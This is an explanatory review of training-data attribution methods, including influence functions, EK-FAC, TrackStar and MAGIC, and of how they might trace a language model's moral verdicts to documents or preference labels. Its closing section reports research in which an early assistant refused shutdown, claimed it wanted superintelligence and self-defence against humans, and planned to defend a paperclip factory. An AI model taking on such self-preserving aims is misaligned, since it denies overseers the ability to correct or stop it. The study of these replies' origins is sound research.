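# Training-data attribution as evidence for the sources of a language model's moral judgments

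## What it means to trace a moral judgment to training data

Training-data attribution is any method that scores the examples in a model's training set by how much they contributed to a given output. The idea comes from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel in 1974 described how far a single observation can sway an estimate. Koh and Liang (2017) brought it into deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Researchers have since applied it to language models, which learn from very large bodies of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Most of that work concerns facts and skills, and moral judgments are a newer target. When a method finds the page from which a model learned the capital of Poland, anyone can check the page against an atlas. Moral judgments have no comparable reference, so it is less clear what a successful trace would establish.

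Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to slaughter pigs with a gas that distresses them before they lose consciousness, and the chatbot answers that it is. *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026), a study of how writing about animal welfare affects models, lists the humaneness of slaughter methods among the things users ask about. The chatbot's answer could have several sources. The training text may contain a veterinary report on how pigs react to the gas, a campaign leaflet, or a seminar paper on animal minds. Later in training, somebody may have written a sample answer to a similar question, or compared two candidate replies and picked the one that condemned the practice. Or perhaps no text about slaughter mattered much, and the judgment comes from millions of unrelated sentences in which people object to hurting something that can feel.

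### What documents and labels contribute

These candidates belong to different stages of training. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI has published the data for every stage of the models' training. Pretraining comes first and uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other documents (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). In this stage the model is trained only to predict the next token. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Two shorter stages follow. The first uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and the second uses 50 or 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for long documents.

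Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same next-token loss to pairs of a prompt and a good response. Preference training uses preference labels, which record which of two responses to a prompt a person or another model judged better. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. The more traditional method, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, uses a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 ends with a round of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The post-training sets are small compared with the trillions of pretraining tokens. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same recipe up to that last round, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

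Training on a document affects a model's verdict indirectly, by making the document's words more likely in similar contexts. This happens whether the document argues, reports or quotes, so a leaflet that quotes the meat industry to refute it also makes the industry's sentences more likely. A preference label need not contain any moral sentence. An annotator may have picked the reply that condemned the gas for that reason, or because it was shorter and more polite, and the label is the same in both cases. Training on the label only pushes the model towards the chosen reply and away from the rejected one.

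Either pretraining or post-training could matter more for a given verdict. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, elicited moral judgments from pretrained models with an algorithm that needs no human labels. Fine-tuning on those judgments worked at least as well as fine-tuning on human labels, so much of the capacity for moral judgment seems to exist before any training on preference labels. The LessWrong post *Where do LLM values come from* describes a test of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter assistant on 43,960 value-laden queries at each stage of post-training. The ranking of the model's values changed most during supervised fine-tuning and DPO. These findings are compatible, because pretraining may supply the judgments a model can make while post-training may determine which ones it gives.

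### Turning a verdict into a number

Attribution needs a quantity that varies smoothly with the model's parameters, and a paragraph in a chat window is not one. The usual device is to fix a prompt and two competing answers and to compare their probabilities:

f = log p("wrong") − log p("not wrong")

If the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.60 and "not wrong" 0.20, then f = log 3, or about 1.10. The value of f is zero when the two answers are equally likely and negative when the model leans towards permitting the act. "Not wrong" takes at least two tokens, so its log probability is the log probability of "not" plus that of "wrong" given "not". The prompt and the answers together make up the query, whose sources the method is meant to find.

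A page about abattoirs makes a model better at predicting any sentence about abattoirs, condemning or approving, and the subtraction in f cancels much of that shared gain. Brazilek and Dunn first measured how well their fine-tuned models predicted text about animal welfare, and two features of the training passages, moral vocabulary and hedging, seemed to have strong effects. Both effects nearly vanished once the passages they compared shared the same animal-welfare words. So they built 50 pairs of answers with nearly identical vocabulary, one siding with the animals and one acknowledging the concern but concluding otherwise, and took the difference in average log probability per token. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to the attribution scores themselves, taking a training sentence's score for the correct answer minus its score for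 a minimally different incorrect one.

The logarithm also makes changes in small probabilities easier to see. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports an experiment that compares the summed probabilities of words such as "acceptable" and "yes" with those of "unacceptable" and "no". "Acceptable" received a probability below 0.1 on 59 percent of the test items. A rise from 0.02 to 0.04 is barely visible on the probability scale, but on the log scale it is a rise of 0.69, the same as from 0.4 to 0.8.

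However, f measures only a preference between two strings after one prompt, so it doesn't capture a reply that spends three paragraphs weighing the matter. Such measurements also shift with the labels and order of the options, as *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work. An influence computed for a single wording could therefore reflect that wording rather than the moral judgment. Averaging f over several phrasings of the same question is an easy precaution.

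### The leave-one-out effect

Koh and Liang frame attribution as a counterfactual question about how a prediction would change if the model had never had a given training point. The leave-one-out effect measures this change directly. It is the value of f after deleting one example and retraining, minus the original value. If f falls from 1.10 to 1.05 when the model is retrained without the veterinary report, the effect is −0.05, which means the report supported the verdict by 0.05.

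Nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for every document. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model takes about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at market rates. Measuring the leave-one-out effect of a single document would require a second run. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, count about 1.26 billion distinct documents in the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, so measuring the effect of each one would cost about $3.5 quadrillion. The results would also be hard to interpret, because training involves chance (the starting parameters, the order of the data) and two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. Sindlinger and colleagues list this sensitivity among the theoretical objections to the leave-one-out effect. The effect of removing one page in a billion would probably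 be too small to distinguish from this random variation.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates the effect of deleting a training example without retraining the model. It uses calculus to estimate how the trained model would differ if that example had been given slightly more or less weight, rather than deleted.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z when the model has parameters θ, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimize the average loss over all n examples. Give one example z some extra weight ε. The model now settles at a new point θ(ε), the minimum of

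(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

With ε = 0 this is the model as trained. With ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to deleting z. At a minimum the slope is zero, so for every small ε

(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The sum turns into H · dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The last term leaves ∇L(z, θ̂). Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

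dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

and the chain rule carries that movement over to the verdict:

df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The influence function combines the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training gradient. A positive value means that extra weight on training example z strengthens the answer "wrong". Multiplying the value by −1/n, where n is the number of training examples, estimates the effect of leaving z out. Koh and Liang took f, the quantity being measured, to be the loss on a test example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for any measurable quantity, so f can represent a moral verdict.

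The training gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters, and the query gradient ∇f gives the direction that changes the verdict fastest. Without the Hessian, the score would measure only how well these two directions line up. The Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set. In directions where moving the parameters would sharply raise the loss on many other examples, the curvature is high and the pull moves the model only a little. Where the loss on those examples would barely change, the same pull moves it a long way. In Koh and Liang's test of a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a given 7 when the Hessian was left out, but many turned out to be harmful when it was included. A text that condemns cruelty to pigs might likewise weaken a model's condemnation of the gas, and a search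 for texts that agree with the verdict would not reveal this.

### Five ratings

A model with one parameter, θ, is enough to show the whole calculation. Five people rate the wrongness of the gas between 0 and 1, giving 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. The model fits θ by minimizing the average of ½(θ − y)² over the ratings y, which gives the mean, θ = 0.70. The verdict f is θ itself, so the query gradient is 1.

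Removing the dissenter's 0.2 leaves four ratings with a mean of 3.3/4 = 0.825. For the influence estimate, the training gradient is θ − y = 0.70 − 0.2 = 0.5. Each loss has a second derivative of 1, so the average Hessian is also 1. The influence is therefore −0.5, and multiplying it by −1/5 gives a change of +0.10, for an estimate of 0.80.

| Rating removed | Real change in the mean | Influence estimate |
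|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (either one) | −0.050 | −0.04 |
| 0.8 | −0.025 | −0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | +0.125 | +0.10 |

The estimate has the right sign and the right order but underestimates the size of the change every time. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) explains that removing an example takes away both its pull and its share of the curvature, but the influence function accounts only for the pull. Each of the five ratings adds 1 to the total curvature, so the influence function estimates the effect of removing the dissenter as 0.5/5 = 0.10. Only four ratings remain after the removal, so the actual change is 0.5/4 = 0.125. Geometrically, the exact solution θ(ε) = (0.7 + 0.2ε)/(1 + ε) is a curve, and the influence function follows its tangent at ε = 0 out to ε = −0.2.

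With a million ratings, the shortfall would be one part in a million. But it can remain large in a model with about as many parameters as examples, or more, because one example can supply most of the curvature in some direction. In tests on image, text and audio classifiers, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect of removing data. Their correction recomputes the curvature without the removed example, which gives exactly 0.825 for the five ratings.

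Two other results in the table bear on what counts as a "source". Removing the 0.7 changes nothing, although that rater agreed with the final result to the second decimal, because a leave-one-out effect measures how much difference an example makes, not whether it expresses the verdict. The estimates for all five ratings also add up to zero, because the gradients cancel at a minimum. The same holds for any f and any model that sits exactly at the minimum of its average loss, so every verdict has as much influence against it as for it. *Where do LLM values come from* makes a related point about attribution in practice, that any behavior will have a most influential datapoint, so finding one does not explain why the examples on the other side did not prevail.

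The method works well in simple models. For a classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's estimates for the 500 most influential images closely matched the results of actual retraining. Language models violate the assumptions of the derivation. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, the loss has many minima, and a model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. "Retraining" also becomes ambiguous, because it can mean starting again from random parameters or continuing from the trained ones. Rohit and Laird (2024) point out in *Importance of training data points* that the two agree for smooth convex losses but need not agree for neural networks. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) objects that the formula uses only the finished model and therefore cannot separate the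 effect of pretraining data from that of fine-tuning data. This is a serious gap when a moral judgment might come from either documents or preference labels.

### Causes and reasons

If the trace does succeed, philosophers have two main ways to argue from the origin of a belief to whether it is justified. A debunking argument concludes that a belief loses its justification because the process that produced it does not track the truth. A vindicating account supports a belief by showing that the process does track the truth. A verdict on the gas that rested on a slogan copied across thousands of pages would be open to debunking, while somebody could try to vindicate one that rested on careful observation of pigs in distress. Whether the model tracks reasons is a separate question about how its verdict behaves now. A model tracks reasons if it gives its verdict because of the features that make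 the act right or wrong, so that the verdict changes when those features change. One can test for this without any training data. Replacing the gas in the prompt with one that puts the pigs to sleep without distress should lower f, and changing only the apparent politics of the person asking should not affect it. Models may well fail the second test, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justifications to the perceived identity of the user.

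A claim to have traced a moral judgment can thus answer any of three questions:

1. Which data does the method name?
2. Did those data cause the verdict?
3. Does knowing the cause show that the verdict responds to moral reasons?

An attribution score by itself only identifies training data linked to a judgment. Matlin and colleagues call such scores associational, and they checked theirs by making the model unlearn the text the scores had identified. A more direct test is to retrain the model with that data removed, added or altered and see whether f changes as the score predicts. If f dropped from 1.10 to −0.30 without the veterinary reports, the reports caused the verdict. But retraining cannot show whether the model learned from them that the gas hurts pigs or merely that "wrong" tends to follow "pigs" and "gas".

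The same difficulty arises for causes inside the model. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, located components that change 14 models' answers to prompts ending in "is morally". These components contribute about as much to judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence as to moral ones. They do cause the moral answers, but calling them specifically moral on that basis alone would have been a mistake.

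The disagreement about naming and causation is empirical. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, trace what models predict about animal welfare to particular Wikipedia edits, which supports the view that documents are the source. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* supports preference labels as the source, since it traces a harmful behavior to particular preference pairs and reports that retraining without them reduced the behavior. Sceptics can point to the Alignment Forum post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, where filtering out the data that attribution methods selected did no better than random filtering for most behaviors. Others doubt that single examples are the right unit. In the experiments of *Where do LLM values come from*, one percent of a dataset predicted the change in a model's values about as well as the whole dataset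 did, which would fit with the values being spread thinly throughout it. The dispute about reasons is philosophical. Some hold that a known source can discredit or support a model's moral judgment, much as it can for a person's judgment. Others hold that knowing the source doesn't settle at all whether the judgment tracks reasons, since a model can learn either a reason or a turn of phrase from the same veterinary report.

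## How influence is estimated in large language models

Computing the influence formula −∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L for a language model is difficult for two reasons. First, it uses the inverse of the Hessian H, which is too large even to store for a model with billions of parameters. Second, it needs a separate training gradient ∇L for every document, each with as many entries as the model has parameters. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing these gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would cost about as much as pretraining, which meant millions of dollars in 2023, and a naive search would repeat that expense for every query.

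One can first multiply the query gradient by the inverse Hessian, which gives a vector v = H⁻¹∇f, and then take the dot product of v with each document's gradient. This order requires one inverse-Hessian product per query instead of one per document. Earlier researchers computed v with an iterative method. Each step took at least as much computation as a gradient, and accurate results often required thousands of steps. Before 2023, the largest models that anyone had studied with influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters.

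### EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues replaced the iteration with eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC). EK-FAC starts from the Gauss-Newton Hessian G, a substitute for the true Hessian computed as if the model's outputs were a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. G never has negative curvature, whereas the true Hessian can when training stops short of a minimum.

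EK-FAC then treats the layers of the network as independent, which sets every entry of G that links two layers to zero and leaves one block per layer. Even one block is too big. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, and its block has a row and a column for each weight. That makes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, or more than a petabyte at four bytes each.

The Kronecker step shrinks the block. For a single token, the gradient for the weight that links input i to output j is aᵢgⱼ, where aᵢ is the value of the input and gⱼ is the slope of the loss at the output. (The slopes come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, not from the training text.) The entries of the block are averages of products of two such gradients, E[aᵢgⱼaₖgₗ]. If inputs and slopes are statistically independent, each average splits in two:

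E[aᵢgⱼaₖgₗ] ≈ E[aᵢaₖ] · E[gⱼgₗ]

The first factor is an entry of a matrix A, which describes how the inputs vary together, and the second is an entry of a matrix S, which does the same for the slopes. Both matrices are 4,096 by 4,096. The block is then approximately their Kronecker product A ⊗ S, the large matrix that results from multiplying a copy of S by each entry of A. It is enough to store A and S, which together have about 34 million entries, some eight million times fewer than the block. Inverting A ⊗ S also requires inverting only A and S, so if V is the query gradient for this layer, arranged as a matrix, its product with the inverse is S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

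Independence is a strong assumption, and the influence estimate can be wrong when it fails. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and a and g are both 2 on half the tokens and both 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of a²g², which is 8. The split gives E[a²] · E[g²] = 2 · 2 = 4, and dividing by 4 instead of 8 doubles the influence. EK-FAC corrects this error by changing the eigenvalues. It keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S, the directions in which the matrix only stretches a vector, but measures the stretch along each one directly, as the average squared gradient in that direction. For the single weight, this gives the true value of 8. For the large layer, it adds 16.8 million corrected eigenvalues, for a total of about 50 million stored numbers.

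The training data hardly constrain the parameters in many directions, so the eigenvalues for those directions are close to zero, and dividing by them produces enormous influences. EK-FAC therefore uses damping, which adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue. Dividing by an eigenvalue of 0.0001 multiplies the query gradient by 10,000, but with λ = 0.01 the multiplier is about 99. As λ grows, the curvature matters less, and the ranking approaches one based on gradients alone.

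With G and damping in place, the formula estimates how the trained model would respond to extra weight on a document if a penalty held it close to its present parameters and outputs, instead of estimating the leave-one-out effect. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against that response, not against retraining. They expect the method to miss large reorganizations of what a model has learned. For example, if the model got its concept of cruelty from a few thousand documents early in training, EK-FAC might not detect their influence.

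### Searching the corpus

Once EK-FAC has made v cheap, the documents' gradients become the main expense. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce it.

The first is TF-IDF filtering, a standard text-search technique that scores each document by the tokens it shares with the query, giving rare tokens more weight. Grosse and colleagues kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query and computed influences only for those. For the question about gassing pigs, such a filter would keep veterinary reports and campaign leaflets but discard a novel in which a child begs someone to stop hitting a dog. If the model's verdict came from millions of scenes like that one, the search would miss them and overstate how much the verdict depends on writing about slaughter. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which hides cases where a model generalizes between texts that have few words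 in common.

Query batching avoids the filter. A document's gradient doesn't depend on the query, so one pass over the documents can serve many queries if all the query vectors fit in memory. Only a handful would fit in their raw form, so Grosse and colleagues stored each layer's part of v as a matrix of rank 32, the product of a matrix with 32 columns and a matrix with 32 rows. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, this takes about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and it barely changed the scores. Hundreds of queries could then share a single pass.

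Grosse and colleagues used these methods to apply influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters, but with several omissions. They computed influences only for the multilayer perceptron layers, which process each token separately, and held fixed the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. In the largest models, they split each layer's block further to save memory. They searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. They also used only pretrained models, even when the answer in the query came from a fine-tuned assistant. This may be the most serious omission for moral verdicts, because a search limited to pretraining data can never identify a preference label as a source.

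In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied EK-FAC to the supervised fine-tuning data of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They estimated the data's influence on the average log probability of 300 sample replies in which a model declines to answer an unanswerable question. A set of moral verdicts could replace those replies. For pretraining data, Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues that used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

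EK-FAC can also divide a document's influence among its tokens, since the document's gradient is a sum with one term per token. This can show which paragraph of a long veterinary report matters. The division is less reliable for single words, because attention brings information from the rest of the passage into each token's term. Grosse and colleagues learned little from the sign of an individual token's score.

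### Working with gradients alone

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) sorts attribution methods into those that approximate the Hessian, those that compress the gradients, those that follow the course of training and those that retrain on random subsets of the data. Retraining on subsets takes too much computation for a large language model, which leaves the first three.

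Gradient similarity, the simplest method, drops the Hessian and scores a document by ∇f · ∇L or by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A variant named TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Without the Hessian, the score has the defect Koh and Liang saw in their digit classifier, where every image of a 7 seemed to help. The raw dot product also favors long documents, whose gradients tend to be large.

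TrackStar puts back some of the curvature and compresses the rest. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, process every gradient in four steps:

1. Divide each entry by its typical size, which the optimizer has already recorded during training.
2. Multiply by a random matrix that compresses billions of entries into 65,536.
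3. Correct the compressed gradient with an approximate Hessian, built from the gradients of many examples.
4. Scale the result to length 1.

The influence score is the dot product of the processed document gradient and the processed query gradient. Chang and colleagues applied this method to a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training corpus, about 160 billion tokens, without filtering any out first. The full gradients would fill roughly 12 exabytes, but the compressed ones took 87 terabytes, and the researchers could reuse them for every later query.

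Compression loses information, and for the 8-billion-parameter model the results were still improving at 65,536 dimensions, the most that storage allowed. Scaling the vectors to length 1 stops long and unusual passages from dominating the ranking, but it also removes information about the size of the effect. TrackStar scores can therefore rank one leaflet above another without showing how far f would fall if both were removed from the training data.

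The approximate Hessian in step 3 needs particular care with moral queries. Chang and colleagues mix in the gradients of the queries, which gives less weight to whatever all the queries share. For factual questions, this mostly suppresses template wording such as "is located in the following country". But if all the prompts end in "is morally wrong", the shared part may include much of what the model has learned about wrongness in general, and the method would rank the sources of that learning lower. Chang and colleagues concede that the choice of what to suppress is somewhat subjective.

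*DataInf* (2023) estimates influence in models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small pair of matrices alongside each layer. The exact formula averages the curvature over all training examples and then inverts the average. DataInf instead inverts each example's curvature separately, using a simple closed form, and then averages the inverses. With two examples of curvature 1 and 3, the exact inverse is 1/2, while the average of the separate inverses is (1 + 1/3)/2, or about 0.67. This approximation makes the method orders of magnitude faster than its predecessors, and it needs little memory. It covers only the fine-tuning data, so it might trace a verdict to fine-tuning examples but never to a pretraining document.

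In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) estimate influence without computing gradients for the training documents. They take a text the model produced and train two copies of the model on it, one for ten steps to make the text more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. They then rank the training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies. Computing a passage's loss takes less compute than computing its gradient. However, the score is an absolute difference, so a passage that condemns an act and one that defends it could rank equally high. Berdoz and colleagues tested the method only on small GPT-2-style models and at most 230 million tokens.

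### Replacing the Hessian with samples

Bayesian influence functions need no Hessian. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, let the trained parameters wander at random in their neighborhood. Each step combines a gradient on some training data, a pull back towards the trained values and some noise. At every draw they record the loss on each document and the value of f. The influence of document i is then

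−Cov(Lᵢ, f)

the negative covariance of the two over all the draws. If f tends to be high whenever the loss on the veterinary report is low, then the report supports the verdict.

The five ratings from the previous section show why this works. If we leave out the pull towards the trained value, the sampled θ has a mean of 0.70 and a variance of 1/5. The covariance between θ and the loss on the dissenter's rating of 0.2 is (0.70 − 0.2) · 1/5 = 0.10. The influence is therefore −0.10, so removing the rating should raise θ by 0.10, as the ordinary influence function predicts. In more complicated models, the covariance also captures higher-order effects, which the Hessian misses.

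The method works for any differentiable model, including its attention layers, and can compare every token of a document with every token of a query. Sampling takes the most computation, because every draw requires a pass over all the candidate documents and queries. Kreer and colleagues judge the method more efficient than EK-FAC for a few queries or for single tokens, but less efficient when many queries can share EK-FAC's initial computation. It avoids EK-FAC's structural errors but introduces sampling uncertainty. The strength of the pull and the amount of noise determine which neighborhood the samples describe, and there is no rigorous theory yet for setting them. Kreer and colleagues demonstrate the method on Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model.

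### Differentiating through the training run

All the methods so far can work from a finished model, so they have difficulty accounting for when the model saw a document. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead treats the whole training run as a function that takes the weights on the training examples as inputs and outputs f. The derivative of f with respect to an example's weight is the exact influence of that example on that run.

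In an example training run of two steps, the parameter θ starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway towards one rating. The first rating, 0.2, moves θ to 0.1. The second, 0.8, moves it to 0.45. MAGIC works backwards to find each rating's influence. The second step contributed 0.35 and no later step changed that, so its rating has an influence of 0.35. The first step contributed 0.1, but the second step halved it, which leaves an influence of 0.05. Retraining confirms both numbers, since θ ends at 0.4 without the first rating and at 0.1 without the second. If the ratings had come in the opposite order, their influences would have been different.

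A real run has thousands of steps, and going backwards through it requires the model's state at every step. Storing all these states would take too much space. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced REPLAY, an algorithm that saves only some states and recomputes the others as needed. Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation per query as training the model. For a single query on a small image classifier, MAGIC took 15 minutes on one processor, and EK-FAC was 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of queries, while EK-FAC's hardly grows. Based on Ettinger and colleagues' estimate of the cost of training Olmo 3, using MAGIC for one moral question would cost between $8 million and $14 million. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) seeks to recover the derivatives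 for many queries together.

MAGIC also fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so it estimates influence on one particular model, not on what training on these data would produce on average. It works only if small changes in the weights given to the training data have smooth effects, which is often not the case in ordinary training. One remedy is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the analysis then excludes the data from those steps. The calculation can also overflow on long runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that this happened over the full training run of an 86-million-parameter model, but that windows of 100 steps gave usable results for a 152-million-parameter model.

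In practice, researchers apply MAGIC mainly to fine-tuning, with the pretrained model as a given. Such an analysis could identify which fine-tuning examples shifted a verdict from what it was after pretraining, but it could not compare their influence with that of the pretraining documents. SOURCE, a compromise that needs less compute, divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and the gradients as constant within each.

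### Tools, scale and cost

Several free software libraries now implement these methods. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) report in *Bergson* that Kronfluence, which computes EK-FAC, handles models up to the size of LLaMA-3-8B. Their own library, also called Bergson, offers EK-FAC and the first open versions of TrackStar, SOURCE and MAGIC. They advise researchers to choose the method closest to full differentiation that their available compute allows, because in their test on a small model, the methods that used more compute were more accurate. However, SOURCE and MAGIC need checkpoints saved during training, and companies that release open-weight models often publish only the final one. In those cases, outsiders can use these two methods only on their own fine-tuning runs.

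The Bergson library can also be used to attribute verdicts that run to several paragraphs. The user has the model write several replies to one prompt, and a second model scores each reply for the behavior in question, such as condemning the gas. Bergson then builds the query gradient from all the replies, weighting each by its score relative to the group. If the second model wrongly scores a reply as condemnation, that error carries into the attribution.

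Published figures on scale can mislead, because the largest models and the largest corpora come from different experiments. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran gradient similarity and EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters, using four processors, but only to test speed on 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a model with 7 billion parameters, trained through LoRA adapters on 130 million tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens but scored samples of about 5 million sentences, because scoring everything would have taken too much computation. The 2024 search by Chang and colleagues is still the most extensive of these, and Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 37 times as many tokens as their corpus contains. At the same rate of storage, a TrackStar index for Olmo 3 would take about 3 petabytes.

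| Method | Quantity estimated | Main cost | Largest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Alignment of document and query gradients, without curvature | One gradient per document | 110B parameters, 512 sequences (Liu and colleagues) |
| EK-FAC | Response of a model held near its trained state | Fitting the curvature once, then one gradient per document | 110B parameters, 512 sequences (Liu and colleagues); in a corpus search, 52B parameters, part of the corpus (Grosse and colleagues) |
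| TrackStar | Cosine of compressed, corrected gradients | One gradient per document; 87 TB of storage | 8B parameters, 160B tokens (Chang and colleagues) |
| DataInf | Influence on LoRA adapters, with averaging after inversion | Gradients of the adapters only | LoRA-tuned language and image models (*DataInf*) |
| Bayesian influence functions | Covariance of document loss and f near the trained model | A pass over all documents at every draw | 2.8B parameters (Kreer and colleagues) |
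| MAGIC | Exact derivative of f through one training run | 3 to 5 training runs per query | 7B parameters with LoRA, 130M tokens (Quirke and colleagues) |

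## The case that moral outputs can be traced to documents

If documents are the source of a model's moral outputs, an influence search should find texts that plausibly teach those outputs, and training a model on such texts should make the outputs more likely. Researchers have found evidence of both kinds, but they have mostly studied stated goals, facts about companies and answers to survey questions, which differ from judgments that an act is right or wrong.

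### Shutdown, paperclips and superintelligence

The best-known evidence comes from replies in which an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic sounded like a dangerous machine. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to search for the sources of three of these replies. In the shutdown query, a user says that an experiment is over and asks the assistant to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning. In the superintelligent query, a user asks about the assistant's goals, and it answers that it wants to become superintelligent, gather resources and defend itself against humans. In the paperclips query, which is based on a standard thought experiment about AI risk, a user asks how a superintelligent agent would produce a large number of paperclips. The assistant's plan includes defending the factory against attempts to stop production.

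Grosse and colleagues ran these queries on pretrained models of several sizes. They also ran a trade query, in which a user proposes that the assistant accept slightly harmful replies now in return for slightly unhelpful ones later, and the assistant calls this a terrible idea. The smallest and largest models gave very different results. These are examples from near the top of each ranking, with influence scores where the paper prints them:

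| Query | Model with 810 million parameters | Model with 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | A history of Anglican bishops in America; a report on an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing" | A science-fiction scene in which a crew leaves the computer Hal behind; a story about a man dying of thirst |
| Paperclips | The word "paper" repeated over and over (0.910) | An article on machines that might hide their abilities to protect themselves (0.075) |
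| Superintelligent | Notes on a Minecraft server where players gather resources and defend themselves (0.229) | An essay on why a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable its off switch (0.088) |
| Trade | A comment containing the phrase "race to the bottom" (0.681) | An article on designing the objectives of a cleaning robot (0.126) |

The smaller model's top 20 sequences for the shutdown query all shared short strings of words with the query but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. The larger model's top 20 were mostly science fiction about machines that behave like living things and often want to survive. The top sequences for the paperclips and superintelligent queries were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

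Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions from its training text at a high level of abstraction. Copying seems unlikely because they found no near-identical sentences behind the assistant's replies, and their method can detect copying. When they searched for the sources of six famous quotations, the top results always contained the exact passage. The results for different layers of the network also fit their conclusion. When they counted only influence on the upper third of the layers, the top result for the superintelligent query was a management text about organizations that "survive and thrive", a phrase from the assistant's reply. When they counted only the middle third, it was the essay about the off switch.

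The researchers also considered an alternative explanation, that the assistant had worked out for itself that an agent with almost any goal has reason to avoid being shut down. If so, they would expect texts about complex plans among the top results, and they saw none. They call this weak evidence against the explanation, because a general ability to plan could draw on so many documents that no single one would stand out.

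Each score estimates how much one more copy of the document would raise the log probability of the whole reply. The essay's score of 0.088 implies an estimated increase of about 9 percent in the reply's probability. That is a large effect for one document in a huge corpus, but it doesn't make the essay the only source of the reply. Grosse and colleagues stress that many sequences each contribute a small amount. They also left out of their examples any sequence whose influence was concentrated on a handful of words, because such sequences often looked irrelevant. It is unclear whether those results were errors or real influences, so the published examples may make the pattern look tidier than it is.

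Grosse and colleagues analyzed only pretrained models, all smaller than the assistant. Their results can therefore explain why a pretrained model might say it refuses to be shut down, but not why the assistant said so.

The refusal also isn't a moral verdict, because the assistant says that it would prefer to go on existing, not that shutting it down would be wrong. The reply to the trade query comes closer, since the assistant condemns the bargain and says that no AI system should accept it. The article about the cleaning robot, which the search found for this query, shares the reply's general subject, how to stop a machine from doing damage while it pursues a goal, but the published extract doesn't discuss whether a little harm is acceptable in exchange for more help.

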